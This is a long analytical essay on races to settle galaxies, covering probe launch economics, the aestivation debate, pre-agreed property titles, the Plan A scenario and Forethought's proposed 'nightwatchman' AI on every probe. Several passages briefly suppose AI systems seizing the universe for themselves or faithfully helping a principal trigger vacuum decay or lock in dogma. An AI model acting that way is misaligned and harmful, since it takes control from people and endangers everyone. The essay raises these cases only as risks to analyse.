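Another commenter worried about mutants, settlers who lose the instruction to produce welfare and then outcompete the rest. On Shulman's figures, losing that instruction would make a mutant only a trillionth faster. A mutant that never stopped expanding would be more dangerous, because once no empty systems were left, it could grow only by taking other settlers' systems.

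The same commenter pointed out that if settlers cannot defend their systems using few resources, they will have to put everything they have into weapons. Shulman thought the distances between stars would help defenders, but conceded that the need for defence might disrupt very long plans, such as drawing energy from a system slowly over trillions of years to compute at lower temperatures. In that case, he said, the owners could at least use up their resources quickly and get some computation out of them.

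The commenter also doubted that anyone would build a probe to make strangers happy, since its builders would gain nothing. Shulman expected the first launches to need a huge mobilisation, and thought people would more readily support a project that promised defence, scientific information or something else they valued than one that only made more probes. This argument would be weaker if launches became so cheap that they didn't need broad support.

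### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg designed an expansion of that kind, and nearly every star settled in it belongs to the last generation. It begins with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and make mirrors that orbit the Sun. The mirrors send back more power for mining, so growth compounds, and after about 31 years Mercury is gone and the mirrors surround the Sun.

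Electromagnetic launchers then fire the probes, which need fuel only to slow down. Each probe has to deliver a 30-gram machine that can build everything else from local rock. To show that a machine this small is plausible, Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a one-gram acorn can build a large structure that makes more acorns. They worked out three versions of the probe, each with a different braking engine. The times below assume that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that half of this power ends up in the probes.

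| Braking engine | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass per probe | Galaxies within reach | Time to power all launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Six hours is less than a ten-trillionth of the Sun's lifetime. One swarm in each galaxy can launch the probes for all the galaxy's other stars, so the expansion draws on very few stars and leaves the rest intact for their new owners.

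These figures are for one fleet, and billions of principals might each want their own. If eight billion people each sent a full fusion-powered fleet, the launches would take about 5.5 million years of the Sun's output. Ord calculates that the reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year, so everyone together would lose about 0.1% of it to the delay. The result depends heavily on the machine's weight. Armstrong and Sandberg took 500 tonnes as an upper limit, and at that weight a single fusion-powered fleet needs 11,400 years of the Sun's output. Eight billion of them would need about 90 trillion years, thousands of times longer than the Sun will last, so people would have to share fleets or fight over the launchers.

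Rivals may also use more energy than expansion requires. If fusion is the best engine available, stopping a 30-gram machine from 80% of the speed of light takes a probe of about 14 tonnes, while stopping it from 99% takes one of 1.3 billion tonnes. Launching the heavier probe would use about half as much energy as launching the whole fleet in the table. Ignoring cosmic expansion, it would reach a galaxy a billion light years away about 240 million years before the slower probe. Someone who badly wanted that galaxy might think the head start worth the energy, and a rival might then use as much. Neither would gain an advantage, and both would have far less energy left. In 2018, Sandberg considered how far such a contest would go.

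If expansion takes few resources, more groups can compete. Armstrong and Sandberg list some that might launch on their own once they had the means, including religious movements, people fleeing a dominant power and utilitarians who want to spread happiness. They add that a government could decide to claim every galaxy first, just to keep such groups from getting away. The strongest evidence that expansion need not use many resources is therefore also evidence that many people could start it without permission.

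### Waiting for a colder universe

Settlers who used almost no resources in the race might still waste what they gained by using it too soon. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced civilisations would gather resources and then lie dormant for over a trillion years. They called this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer, and offered it as an explanation for why astronomers see no aliens.

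The argument begins with a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but it still has to correct its errors, which requires erasing bits. A joule therefore powers more corrections in colder surroundings. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will cool for about 1.4 trillion years before leveling off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule saved until then would power about 10³⁰ times as many corrections. By this estimate, the mass of the Earth would eventually support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today. Sandberg and his colleagues also mention a nearer stopping point, about 270 billion years away,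 after which colder surroundings no longer make errors rarer. A joule saved until that point would support roughly 300 million times as much computation as it would now.

If this were right, competition would be far more disastrous than Hanson's model suggested, because anyone who felt too insecure to wait would lose nearly everything. Sandberg and colleagues assume that their civilisations have solved their coordination problems and can hold their territory. These civilisations would leave machines to guard against invaders and any of their own members who tried to start early.

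The physicist Charles Bennett, who did early work on reversible computing, joined Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel in a rebuttal. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the factor of 10³⁰ depends on where the disorder goes. Correcting an error moves its randomness somewhere else, and Landauer's formula gives the price of moving it into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of things that could still become more disordered, such as a hot body near a cold one. An engine running between the two can clean up errors until their temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase is

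(S_max − S)/ln 2,

where S is the pair's entropy at the start, measured in units of k, and S_max is its entropy once the temperatures are equal. The temperature of the background doesn't appear, so waiting gains nothing.

Waiting helps only after settlers control all the matter they can reach and have let it settle to a single temperature. They can then exploit only the temperature difference between that matter and the colder background. If the matter is x times as hot as the background, they can erase a number of bits proportional to x − 1 − ln x. For matter at 300 degrees above absolute zero and a background at 3 degrees, this is about 94 units. If they wait until the background has cooled to 0.003 degrees, they get about 100,000. Settlers who use the difference at once, and keep using it as it slowly returns, get the 94 units and almost nothing more.

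Even this reason for waiting disappears as long as there is spare matter. Settlers can build an insulated container, trap some background radiation inside it and transfer their disorder there. They can reverse the process later because they still have the container. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is an extra reason to seize as much of the universe as possible, including matter that has no energy left to give. They caution that their model is simple and that a realistic treatment of cosmic expansion might change the answer.

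The rebuttal seems sound, and its consequences for competing principals are mixed. Someone who can't guard a galaxy for a trillion years can use it now without giving up a factor of 10³⁰ in computation, so Shulman's fallback of computing quickly sacrifices much less than it seemed to. An owner who feels safe can still do better by computing slowly, because a physical computer creates more disorder per step the faster it runs. But people who might have left burnt-out stars and cold gas to others now have a reason to claim those too, and no physical reason to wait.

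## The view that ownership agreed in advance removes the race

In both Hanson's model and Shulman's, settlers win a star by landing there first, and that rule creates most of the reason to hurry. If everyone already recognised one person as a galaxy's owner, a rival who got there a million years before the owner would gain nothing. The owner could send a slow, cheap probe and lose only the use of the galaxy until it arrived.

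Haddock's homesteaders lost the plot's whole surplus of 1,100 by moving west ten years too soon. If the government had auctioned the plot beforehand, bidders would have offered up to 1,100, as valued in year t, and the winner would have waited until year t to move. The treasury could then have spent the 1,100, which nobody gets in the race.

The savings in space could be much larger. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion engine, a racer might build a probe of more than a billion tonnes instead of about 14 tonnes just to beat a rival. An owner with secure title would build the heavier probe only if the extra years in the galaxy were worth the extra mass.

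Owners could also share transport. In a race, billions of people might each send a fleet, mostly to the same galaxies. If they had agreed in advance who owned what, one fleet would be enough, with each probe carrying instructions from the owner of its destination. They could trade too, so someone who wanted neighbours could swap a remote galaxy for part of a nearby one.

Speed would still have some value. Cosmic expansion puts the most distant galaxies beyond the reach of slow probes, so the galaxies' owners would have to pay for fast ones or get nothing. A register drawn up on Earth also wouldn't bind settlers from another civilisation, so if any were on their way, it would still matter who arrived first.

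### Parcels, recognition and enforcement

Ownership requires parcels that people can tell apart. Astronomers have measured distances to only tens of millions of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord counts as reachable, so most deeds would have to describe a region and whatever is in it. But a galaxy moving at 300 kilometres a second covers a million light years in a billion years. It could leave its region before the owner's probe arrived, so the deed would have to cover the galaxy wherever it moved.

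Parcels will also differ in value, and nobody will know by how much. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention has a method for this. A company that wants to mine the international seabed marks out two areas it considers equally valuable, and an international authority picks one to keep in reserve. The company has no reason to make one area worse than the other, because it might end up with the worse one.

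Everyone able to launch probes has to recognise the titles. If one group refuses, it can take whatever the others are approaching slowly, and the people who trusted the register lose most. Recognition would be easiest to secure before anyone could reach the stars, but the solar system's resources may be within reach sooner. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could seize them and turn a temporary technological lead into permanent material superiority. Whoever held most of the Sun's output would also control the launchers, and titles to distant galaxies would be worth little to people who couldn't get there.

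Enforcement is hardest at the destination. Writers on space often hope for defence dominance, a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it. But this would protect whoever occupied the territory first, whether owner or squatter. An owner whose probe arrived to find the galaxy occupied would have a valid title but no way to enforce it. Enforcing agreed titles therefore requires either stopping the wrong probes from leaving or controlling what probes do when they land. The nightwatchman, an AI that every probe would have to carry to enforce a few universal rules, is an example of the second approach.

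Announcing a division can also start a race on Earth. If shares depend on wealth or bargaining power on a certain date, people will spend the years before it trying to get richer or more powerful. Equal shares per person would avoid that but reward anyone who could multiply quickly, for instance by running many copies of a digital mind and registering each as a person. Shares have to depend on something people can't easily acquire, such as having been alive before anyone proposed the division.

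### Claims on space in Plan A

The fullest recent proposal of this kind is part of *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists its authors as Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. They call the main course of events Plan A because they recommend it, but they don't predict that it will happen.

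In the scenario Plan A, the United States and China put nearly all advanced computer chips under joint inspection and raise the permitted level of AI together. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) how countries might then settle their differences. Each country would give its AIs its own values or let companies and individuals choose them, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts.

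The division of space appears in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander explains that the team kept it out of the main text because they worried that discussing which auction to use for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. Each person gets a claim they can sell, averaging about a ten-billionth of what humanity can reach, or two galaxies by Ord's count. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered fleet would reach only 762 million galaxies, leaving each person less than a tenth of one, though even that share of a galaxy like the Milky Way would contain billions of stars.

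Owners may do what they like with their regions as long as they follow a few rules, including bans on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, defining these terms is hard and may require help from superintelligent AI. One difficulty is deciding which experiences count as bad in minds quite unlike ours.

Plan A would be easier to enforce than a scheme starting from today's world, because it allows AI-driven industry to grow at full speed only in special zones that all the parties monitor closely. A launcher able to send probes to other galaxies would be a very large project and hard to hide there. The supplement also suggests, in a passage that Forethought quotes, that an AI on each probe could stop the new colony from seizing what belongs to others.

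The supplement discusses ways to spread the decision over time, such as allocating a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Ord estimates that waiting a thousand years would lose only about one part in 5 million of the reachable volume. The delay would also let people correct mistakes in the first round before the second. However, someone could still grab the unallocated galaxies, so the agreement would have to protect them as firmly as the ones that already had owners.

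### Equal shares, auctions and common ownership

Suppose three people have twelve identical galaxies to divide. Ana has plans for eleven and would pay $10 for each. Ben would pay $30 for one as a home and has no use for any others. Cal would pay $6 each for as many as he could get. The table shows what each person's galaxies are worth to them, plus any money they receive and minus any they pay, if galaxies trade at $8 each.

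| Scheme | Ana | Ben | Cal | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, no sales | $40 | $30 | $24 | $0 | $94 |
| Equal shares, sales allowed | $54 | $54 | $32 | $0 | $140 |
| Auction, government keeps the money | $22 | $22 | $0 | $96 | $140 |
| Auction, money split equally | $54 | $54 | $32 | $0 | $140 |
| Common ownership, leases at $8, rent split equally | $54 | $54 | $32 | $0 | $140 |

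If they had raced, taken four galaxies each and destroyed half the value of each galaxy in the process, they would have had $47 in total. Agreeing on ownership in advance doubles that, even without trade. Trade adds another $46, because Ben's three spare galaxies and Cal's four go to Ana, who values them more.

Auctioning resources and dividing the proceeds among everyone gives the same result as giving everyone equal shares that they can sell. The choice between them therefore matters less than who gets the money. If a government or the first company into space keeps the proceeds, Cal gets nothing.

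The table treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. Cal may offer only $6 because he is poor, and if he had Ana's money he might offer $15. In that case, the sales would have moved galaxies away from the person who wanted them most, and the total of $140 would not show this. Anyone who is rich when the trading starts can outbid poorer people who want the galaxies more.

Leases bring in the same money at first, but the galaxies return to the common pool when the leases expire. Cal could then bid again, and so could people who weren't born when the first leases began. Under permanent ownership, a child born after the division gets only what someone chooses to give or sell. But a tenant has less reason than an owner to conserve fuel that will outlast the lease, so the lease would have to limit how much the tenant could burn.

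Common ownership also needs a way to make decisions. If all three have to agree on every lease, Cal can hold out for more, and nobody can use anything in the meantime. If a majority decides, Ben and Cal can vote to give Ana nothing. If they make no rules, each has a reason to take as much as possible before the others do, as on Hardin's pasture.

### Inherited wealth and the sale of claims

The epilogue accepts that some people will buy up others' galaxies, and that the distribution of wealth before advanced AI will partly carry over into space. Critics object to making that distribution permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* sets out the argument that wealth would stop changing hands. Once AI did all the work, including founding companies, nobody could move up by working. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return,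 so each person's share of total wealth would stay the same. People who owned shares in AI companies at the right moment would stay far richer than everyone else.

Some critics argue that unequal ownership of galaxies would mean unequal lifespans, because the energy in a thousand galaxies could run a mind for about a thousand times as long as the energy in one. If they are right, extra galaxies would be worth much more to a rich person than extra houses are now. Someone with one galaxy would still live for an extraordinarily long time, but would die much sooner than someone who got more galaxies only by owning the right shares in the 2030s.

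*Against the permanent underclass* doubts that owners of capital could make themselves a permanent ruling class, since it is unclear how they would keep such a society stable. This doubt does little to support agreeing on ownership in advance. Agreed ownership removes the race only if people expect it to last, and it may not last if most people resent the resulting order.

A ban on selling claims would keep ownership equal. Many countries already prevent people from selling their organs or signing away their pensions. The ban would also leave the main benefit intact, since the race stops once ownership no longer depends on who arrives first. But it would give up the gains from trade, $46 of the $140 in the example. It would also be hard to enforce, because a thousand-year lease or a promise of all future output amounts to a sale, and a rich buyer's AI would look for a contract nobody had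 thought to forbid. People who wanted more than their share would have no lawful way to get it, so they would be more tempted to seize it.

Russia handed out privatisation vouchers from 1992, and many people sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control large companies. Holders of claims on space would be better placed. Each would have an AI working only for them, which could explain what the claim might be worth. Plan A also pays everyone a dividend that reaches $1.6 million a year by 2035, adjusted for deflation, so nobody would have to sell a claim to cover living costs.

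A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that most people would sell. If everyone held a claim, there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, even of the people only mildly interested in their galaxies. Household wealth today is roughly $500 trillion. If buyers spent all of it on ten billion claims, each claim would sell for $50,000. Buyers would want to keep most of their money for other things, so the price would be much lower. In a richer world, both the offers and the sellers' incomes would be higher.

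Ownership could become concentrated through sales without anyone being poor or deceived, because people want different things. A response to *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* distinguishes a desire for material comfort, which a small amount of savings might satisfy once AI is advanced enough, from preferences that no amount of resources would fully satisfy. Someone who wants only comfort might sell two galaxies for the price of a holiday, since they would never use them. The buyers would be people with plans that could use unlimited resources, such as creating as many happy lives as possible or spreading a religion.

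If galaxies sold very cheaply, a government a thousand years later could decide that the sales had been unfair and cancel them. Buyers who expected this would offer even less or hurry to occupy what they had bought. The waiting period suggested in the supplement might help, because people would have time to learn what their claims were worth before selling them.

### Regions that belong to dogmatic owners

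The same commenter thought it unwise to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Rules against slavery and torture would prevent some of the worst outcomes, but an owner who obeyed them could still make a region bleak, for example by creating billions of people who had never heard of another way to live.

Defenders of the proposal replied that the likely alternative is a fight over whose values control everything, which the best values might not win. People once fought wars over religion, and agreeing to tolerate each other's beliefs has worked better than most other arrangements. They suggested adding a right to leave, and one of them expected few settlers to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

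The researcher Wei Dai asked what would stop believers from telling their AIs to keep them faithful forever. Dai thought this would take no long-term planning, because once an AI can do the job well, one of billions of believers will ask for it, and others will copy them to show their own loyalty. The defender agreed that some people would do this but expected them to hold a fairly small part of the universe. Another suggestion was a rule that people may not make permanent commitments without some understanding of what they are giving up.

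Dai's point seems stronger than the hope that dogmas will fade. Dogmas have changed in the past because believers died and their children saw things differently, and a faithful AI could prevent both. An intent-aligned AI has no duty to make its principal more open-minded. A right to leave would help only people who knew about it and had somewhere to go, so other owners would need to set aside room for them.

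Still, a race would not keep galaxies away from fanatics. Someone who believes that God wants every star has more reason than most to burn fuel to reach them. Dividing the galaxies in advance would limit that person to one share plus whatever others agreed to sell, while a race would set no limit.

Another critic asked why the delegates in the scenario don't have their AIs work out the ideal civilisation first and negotiate the treaty afterwards. A co-author of the scenario agreed that letting the AIs solve such problems was basically right, if they turned out to be good enough at philosophy, and said the team had described a particular division to make the future more concrete. The team is therefore more committed to a process for reaching agreement than to tradable claims.

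### Whether anyone would respect the titles

This view assumes that property rights will still be respected. *Dos Capital* asks why anyone should expect private property to last indefinitely on the scale of galaxies, when it isn't secure over the long term even on Earth. A property title is a record that depends on somebody being willing and able to enforce it. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had the stronger force.

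Some sceptics expect superintelligent AIs to keep the universe for themselves, which would be a failure of alignment. Even if the AIs were faithful, their principals could use them to do the same. If one government's AIs controlled most of the industry in the solar system, they would seize other people's galaxies on its orders.

The best reply comes from biology, where John Maynard Smith used game theory in the 1970s to explain why animals often respect each other's territory with nobody to enforce it. Suppose two equally strong animals meet over a prize worth 100, and the loser of a fight loses 300 from injury. If both fight, each loses 100 on average. If both follow the rule that the owner fights and the intruder gives way, and each is the owner half the time, they average 50. Among animals that follow this rule, one that always fights gets 100 when it meets an intruder and loses 100 on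 average when it meets an owner, so it averages zero and the rule sustains itself.

In Maynard Smith's example, the owner was whoever had arrived first, but the rule works with any sign that both sides read the same way. A public register could be that sign. Once most people expected the registered owner to fight and everyone else to give way, each person would have a reason to follow the rule.

But the reply has limits. If losing a fight took away only 50, an animal that always fought would average 62.5 and the rule would collapse. It would also collapse if one side were so much stronger that it risked little by fighting. The rule also requires the owner to be there to fight. A registered galaxy would be empty until its owner's probe arrived, perhaps for billions of years, and a squatter could take it without a fight. Owners who feared this would hurry to occupy their galaxies, which would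 bring back much of the race.

### What space law allows today

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose parties include all the major space powers, forbids any country to grant such titles on its own. Article II prohibits national appropriation of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, by claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. *Common Wealth's Star Wars*, an essay from a British think tank, explains that until recently the usual reading extended this ban to private claims, because private property traditionally depends on a state to guarantee it.

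The dispute is mainly about who owns extracted material. Supporters of space mining compare it with fishing on the high seas, where fishers own their catch although nobody owns the water. Opponents reply that a company that removes all the ice from a crater has in effect appropriated the crater. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, while disclaiming any sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed their own space mining laws between 2017 and 2021.

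In Lueck's terms, these laws give a miner the flow (what it extracts) and leave the stock (what is still in the ground) unowned. On the Moon, that keeps the ground open to the next company. This limit would matter little if machines could take Mercury apart, because whoever extracted the whole planet would own all of it. The laws also give ownership to whoever digs first, so they preserve the incentive to race that titles agreed in advance are meant to remove.

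The Moon Agreement of 1979 comes closest to common ownership. It declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and forbids anyone to own resources still in the ground. Its parties commit to setting up an international system for sharing the benefits when mining is about to become feasible. According to Common Wealth, this allows for claims of redistribution between countries that can reach space and those that can't. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and Saudi Arabia's withdrawal in January 2024 left 17 parties. The agreement also covers the other bodies of the solar system, but not the stars.

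The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, and more than 50 countries had signed by 2025, though not Russia or China. The accords are political commitments without legal force. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation, and the accords provide for safety zones in which operators warn one another and coordinate to avoid interference. Cutie, Aravindan and Norlen (2023) argue in *One Small Step* that the accords do little to settle conflicts between scientific research and mining, such as those over ice near the Moon's poles. Because only a few craters hold such ice, the first operator to declare a safety zone around one might gain much of what ownership would bring.

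The Belfer Center's *Governing Outer Space* (2025) concludes that activity in space is outpacing its governance and that international cooperation has withered since the first space race. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (July 2026) contrasts the legal description of space as "the province of all mankind" with a long American push for deregulation. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for the use of space resources under a plan that runs to 2027. UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, has proposed going further, with binding agreements on sharing resources and a tribunal for disputes over claims.

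A division like Plan A's would need a new treaty or an amendment to the current one, and an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. The current treaty also lets any party leave on one year's notice. The machines Armstrong and Sandberg describe would need about 31 years to turn Mercury into mirrors, so a government could begin the work while still a party and lawfully withdraw long before its first probe was ready to launch.

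## The view that enforcement must travel with every probe

Even if every government kept to an agreement about space until the first probes left, the agreement would still have to hold once the parties were light years apart. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If settlers there seized a region that belonged to someone else, the news would take 2.5 million years to reach Earth. A fleet sent in reply would take slightly longer to arrive, so the settlers would have about five million years to prepare for it.

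Earth could not respond to what a probe does in most reachable galaxies. The probe's trip out and the news's trip back each use up an equal part of Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years. Even if the probe travels at almost the speed of light, news can return to Earth only from the nearer half of that range, which contains an eighth of the reachable galaxies. A police fleet would have to cover the distance a third time, so it could reach only one in 27 of them.

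Governments have never coped with delays as long as those between stars. Forethought cites an observation by Kevin Kohler, who has written about anarchy in space, that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, as when ships carried messages between England and Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. *Governments might prefer bringing resources back to the Solar System*, an online essay, concludes that no government in the Solar System could control settlements beyond the nearest few stars for long. An essay in Nautilus compares a cosmic government to police who arrive three weeks after a robbery, and says that citizens would be just as well off on their own.

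Delayed punishment can still deter. A patient AI that expected its principal to own a galaxy for a trillion years would care about losing it after five million. But someone has to be willing to carry out the punishment, and each potential enforcer would prefer that another did it. Forethought points out that an expedition against a distant aggressor would be difficult and take a lot of resources, and that those in nearby galaxies would all prefer to strengthen their own defences and stay out of the conflict.

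### How the nightwatchman would work

Forethought's proposal, published on 26 August 2026, is that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code and otherwise leaves people alone. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects its citizens, enforces their contracts and does nothing more. The code would require settlers to respect one another's property and forbid them to endanger the universe or cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

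When a probe lands, its nightwatchman is the strongest thing in the new settlement and has to stay that way, a position Forethought calls a decisive strategic advantage. The nightwatchman watches industry grow and checks that each new superintelligent AI either shares its aims or cannot interfere with it. When the settlers want to send out their own probes, it lets a probe leave only if a copy of itself is aboard and the launch follows rules against racing. One such rule might limit the share of a star's energy that settlers can use for launches.

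Putting enforcement on every probe would stop the squatters who threaten any scheme of agreed ownership. If a squatter's probe carries a nightwatchman, the squatter can't build anything when it gets there, and the owner can arrive a million years later and find the galaxy untouched.

The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts for people who wanted it to. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some of his resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy in Andromeda agrees to run copies of Earl in return. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl looks much like one running hedonium, so Andy could secretly make more hedonium instead. Even if Earl found out, he would already have kept his side of the bargain for two million years. A nightwatchman in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers from the first day. It might also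 collect taxes for scientific research or defence against aliens, though Forethought is less sure about this.

A legitimate authority could change the code, for instance after a vote to add a prohibition. Updates would travel no faster than light, so Andromeda would follow the old code for 2.5 million years after Earth had replaced it. As the universe expands, distant settlements will stop receiving messages altogether. Forethought expects the code to need few updates about new physical dangers, because people will probably have learned most of the relevant science before they leave home.

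A nightwatchman has to leave with each probe, because settlers who started without one might outrun or overpower one sent later. If a rogue probe travels at 80% of the speed of light and a nightwatchman sets out 1,000 years later at 99%, it catches up after about 4,200 light years. With the same delay but speeds of 99% and 99.9%, the distance is about 110,000 light years, roughly the width of the Milky Way. Forethought would make exceptions for very slow probes and for probes that cannot copy themselves, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe has to be before it becomes dangerous.

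### Dangers that one settlement could impose on all

The waste from racing might not be large enough to justify putting an unbeatable AI in every settlement. Forethought's case rests at least as much on the risk that a single settlement could destroy everything or create vast suffering within itself.

Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, argues that space settlement increases the risk from dangers that spread by themselves, even though a colony around another star would survive an asteroid that destroyed the Earth. Someone might build self-replicating machines that seek out life and destroy it, or make strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter on contact. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if something tipped a small region into a lower one,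 a bubble of altered physics would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. People in its path would have no warning and would not survive to punish those responsible.

If each of n settlements independently has a chance p of causing such a disaster in a given century, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100 billion settled star systems has a one-in-a-trillion chance of such a disaster per century, the chance of at least one is about 10% per century. It rises to 63% over a thousand years and more than 99% over five thousand. Stone concludes that if such disasters are physically possible, one is effectively certain to happen.

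The argument is weakest on whether these dangers are possible. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, even with the most advanced technology physics allows. On that figure, the risk from vacuum decay never exceeds 25%, however many settlements there are. That would still be an extraordinary risk to take with everything in reach, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of, which Stone suspects make up more than half of the total.

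The calculation also assumes that settlements decide independently, which would be nearly true of billions of AIs with different principals. Stone thinks the most likely motive for destroying a galactic civilisation would be to end suffering across it. Someone could come to want this after long and honest reflection, and an intent-aligned AI would help them do it.

A commenter replied to Stone that superintelligent AI would control the physical world long before anyone settled another star, so no settler could do such a thing. Stone answered that a burst of technological progress might make the first mission possible before superintelligence arrived. Another difficulty with the objection is that superintelligent AIs, each faithful to a different person, could control the physical world without having a common policy on what to prevent.

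Using only known physics, the owner of a galaxy could create minds in torment on a scale far larger than factory farming, either out of cruelty or through a mistake about which minds can suffer. Forethought considers it statistically inevitable that this would happen somewhere among billions of galaxies left to themselves.

### Why strong defences don't stop a race

Some writers hope that distance will keep the peace without enforcement. In *War in space*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in March 2026, Rob Wiblin goes through AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two neighbouring galaxies. Each side has all the technology known physics permits and can use the energy of its whole galaxy. Only three weapons seem practical, and a careful defender can deal with each.

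The most frightening weapon is a laser powered by many stars at once. At 10³⁵ watts, it would deliver enough energy to blow the Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second, and it would strike without warning because its beam travels at the speed of light. But an attacker in Andromeda sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. If a space habitat randomly changes its speed by one metre per second, after five million years it could be anywhere within about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance of where the attacker expected it. A beam 600 kilometres wide would have to hit nearly 300 million billion spots to be sure of striking it. Defenders could therefore leave their predictable homes around stars and live in billions of wandering habitats.

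Projectiles travelling at 90% of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target, but they would give the defenders up to a quarter of a million years of warning. The defenders would only have to blind them and nudge them off course, which takes far less energy than launching them. Invasion fleets would do worst because they have to slow down. Their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years, and they would arrive without supplies to face the industry of an entire galaxy. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would lose more than it could gain, and that the universe would probably settle into a stable patchwork.

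*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) gives another reason to expect this. Defenders who can turn matter into energy can threaten to destroy everything they own before an invader takes it. If they did, an invader who wanted only resources would end up with less than it started with.

The case seems fairly strong for two mature galaxies, but it is weaker for neighbours within one galaxy, who would be much less safe from each other. Between stars five light years apart, an attacker's information is only ten years out of date, and the same habitat could have strayed only about 300,000 kilometres, so the attacker would have to hit about a million spots instead of 300 million billion. New settlements would also be vulnerable, since a machine that has just landed has no sensors or spare habitats.

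Even perfect defence protects only what somebody already holds. Suppose a galaxy is worth 100 to whoever keeps it. If the first settlers had a one-in-five chance of holding it against later arrivals, arriving first would be worth 20. If nobody could dislodge them, arriving first would be worth the full 100, and rivals would have reason to spend up to five times as much on getting there first. In Sandberg's model, nobody can take a claimed system, but groups still race for the unclaimed ones.

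Wiblin expects the division of the universe to depend almost entirely on a land grab that might last a few million years. He infers that little would go to waste in the long run, because nobody would gain from attacking a settled galaxy. This argument addresses waste from war, but a race to claim galaxies would waste resources before they were settled.

Forethought uses the name "galactic anarchy" for a future in which settlers go where they like and govern themselves entirely. The defences that protected a peaceful community would protect a torturer next door just as well, and would do nothing to stop vacuum decay. The freedom still has real appeal, and Forethought quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who described space as a "limitless possibility for escape from world politics". Small communities could try ways of life that a majority would never have approved, and no single error in a universal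 code could ruin all of them.

### Settlers who outrun the law

Anyone who disliked the code could try to leave before it took effect. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, consider what happens when police pursue criminals through space or a powerful group tries to restrain a weaker one. They conclude that competing groups would most likely either flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or expand in all directions to claim as much as possible. They expect both to be fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size that can turn each new source of material into more factories. A mass expansion could also prevent escapes, so the shape of society in space might depend on who expanded first.

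Some fugitives could escape for good. On Ord's figures, about four galaxies pass out of reach every year. If fugitives and police both travel at nearly the speed of light, but the police leave a year later, the fugitives can reach about four galaxies that the police never can. With a lead of a million years, they can reach about four million such galaxies.

Illegal probes would be far easier to stop at home, where signals take hours instead of millennia. Launching one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes takes about as much energy as the world now uses in a year and a half, so nobody could hide a launch today. A civilisation that used the Sun's entire output would produce that much energy in less than three millionths of a second, so an illegal launch would be easy to overlook. Because a probe can copy itself, missing one might be enough for enforcement to fail. Inspectors would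 have to watch every machine capable of launching a probe, starting before the first such machine was finished.

A slow early mission would not be a disaster, because a later, faster ship could overtake it. Stone suggests inviting the slower ship's crew to join the common system, but would still rather ban interstellar travel until that system exists, because the crew might refuse.

### One government, or none beyond the Sun

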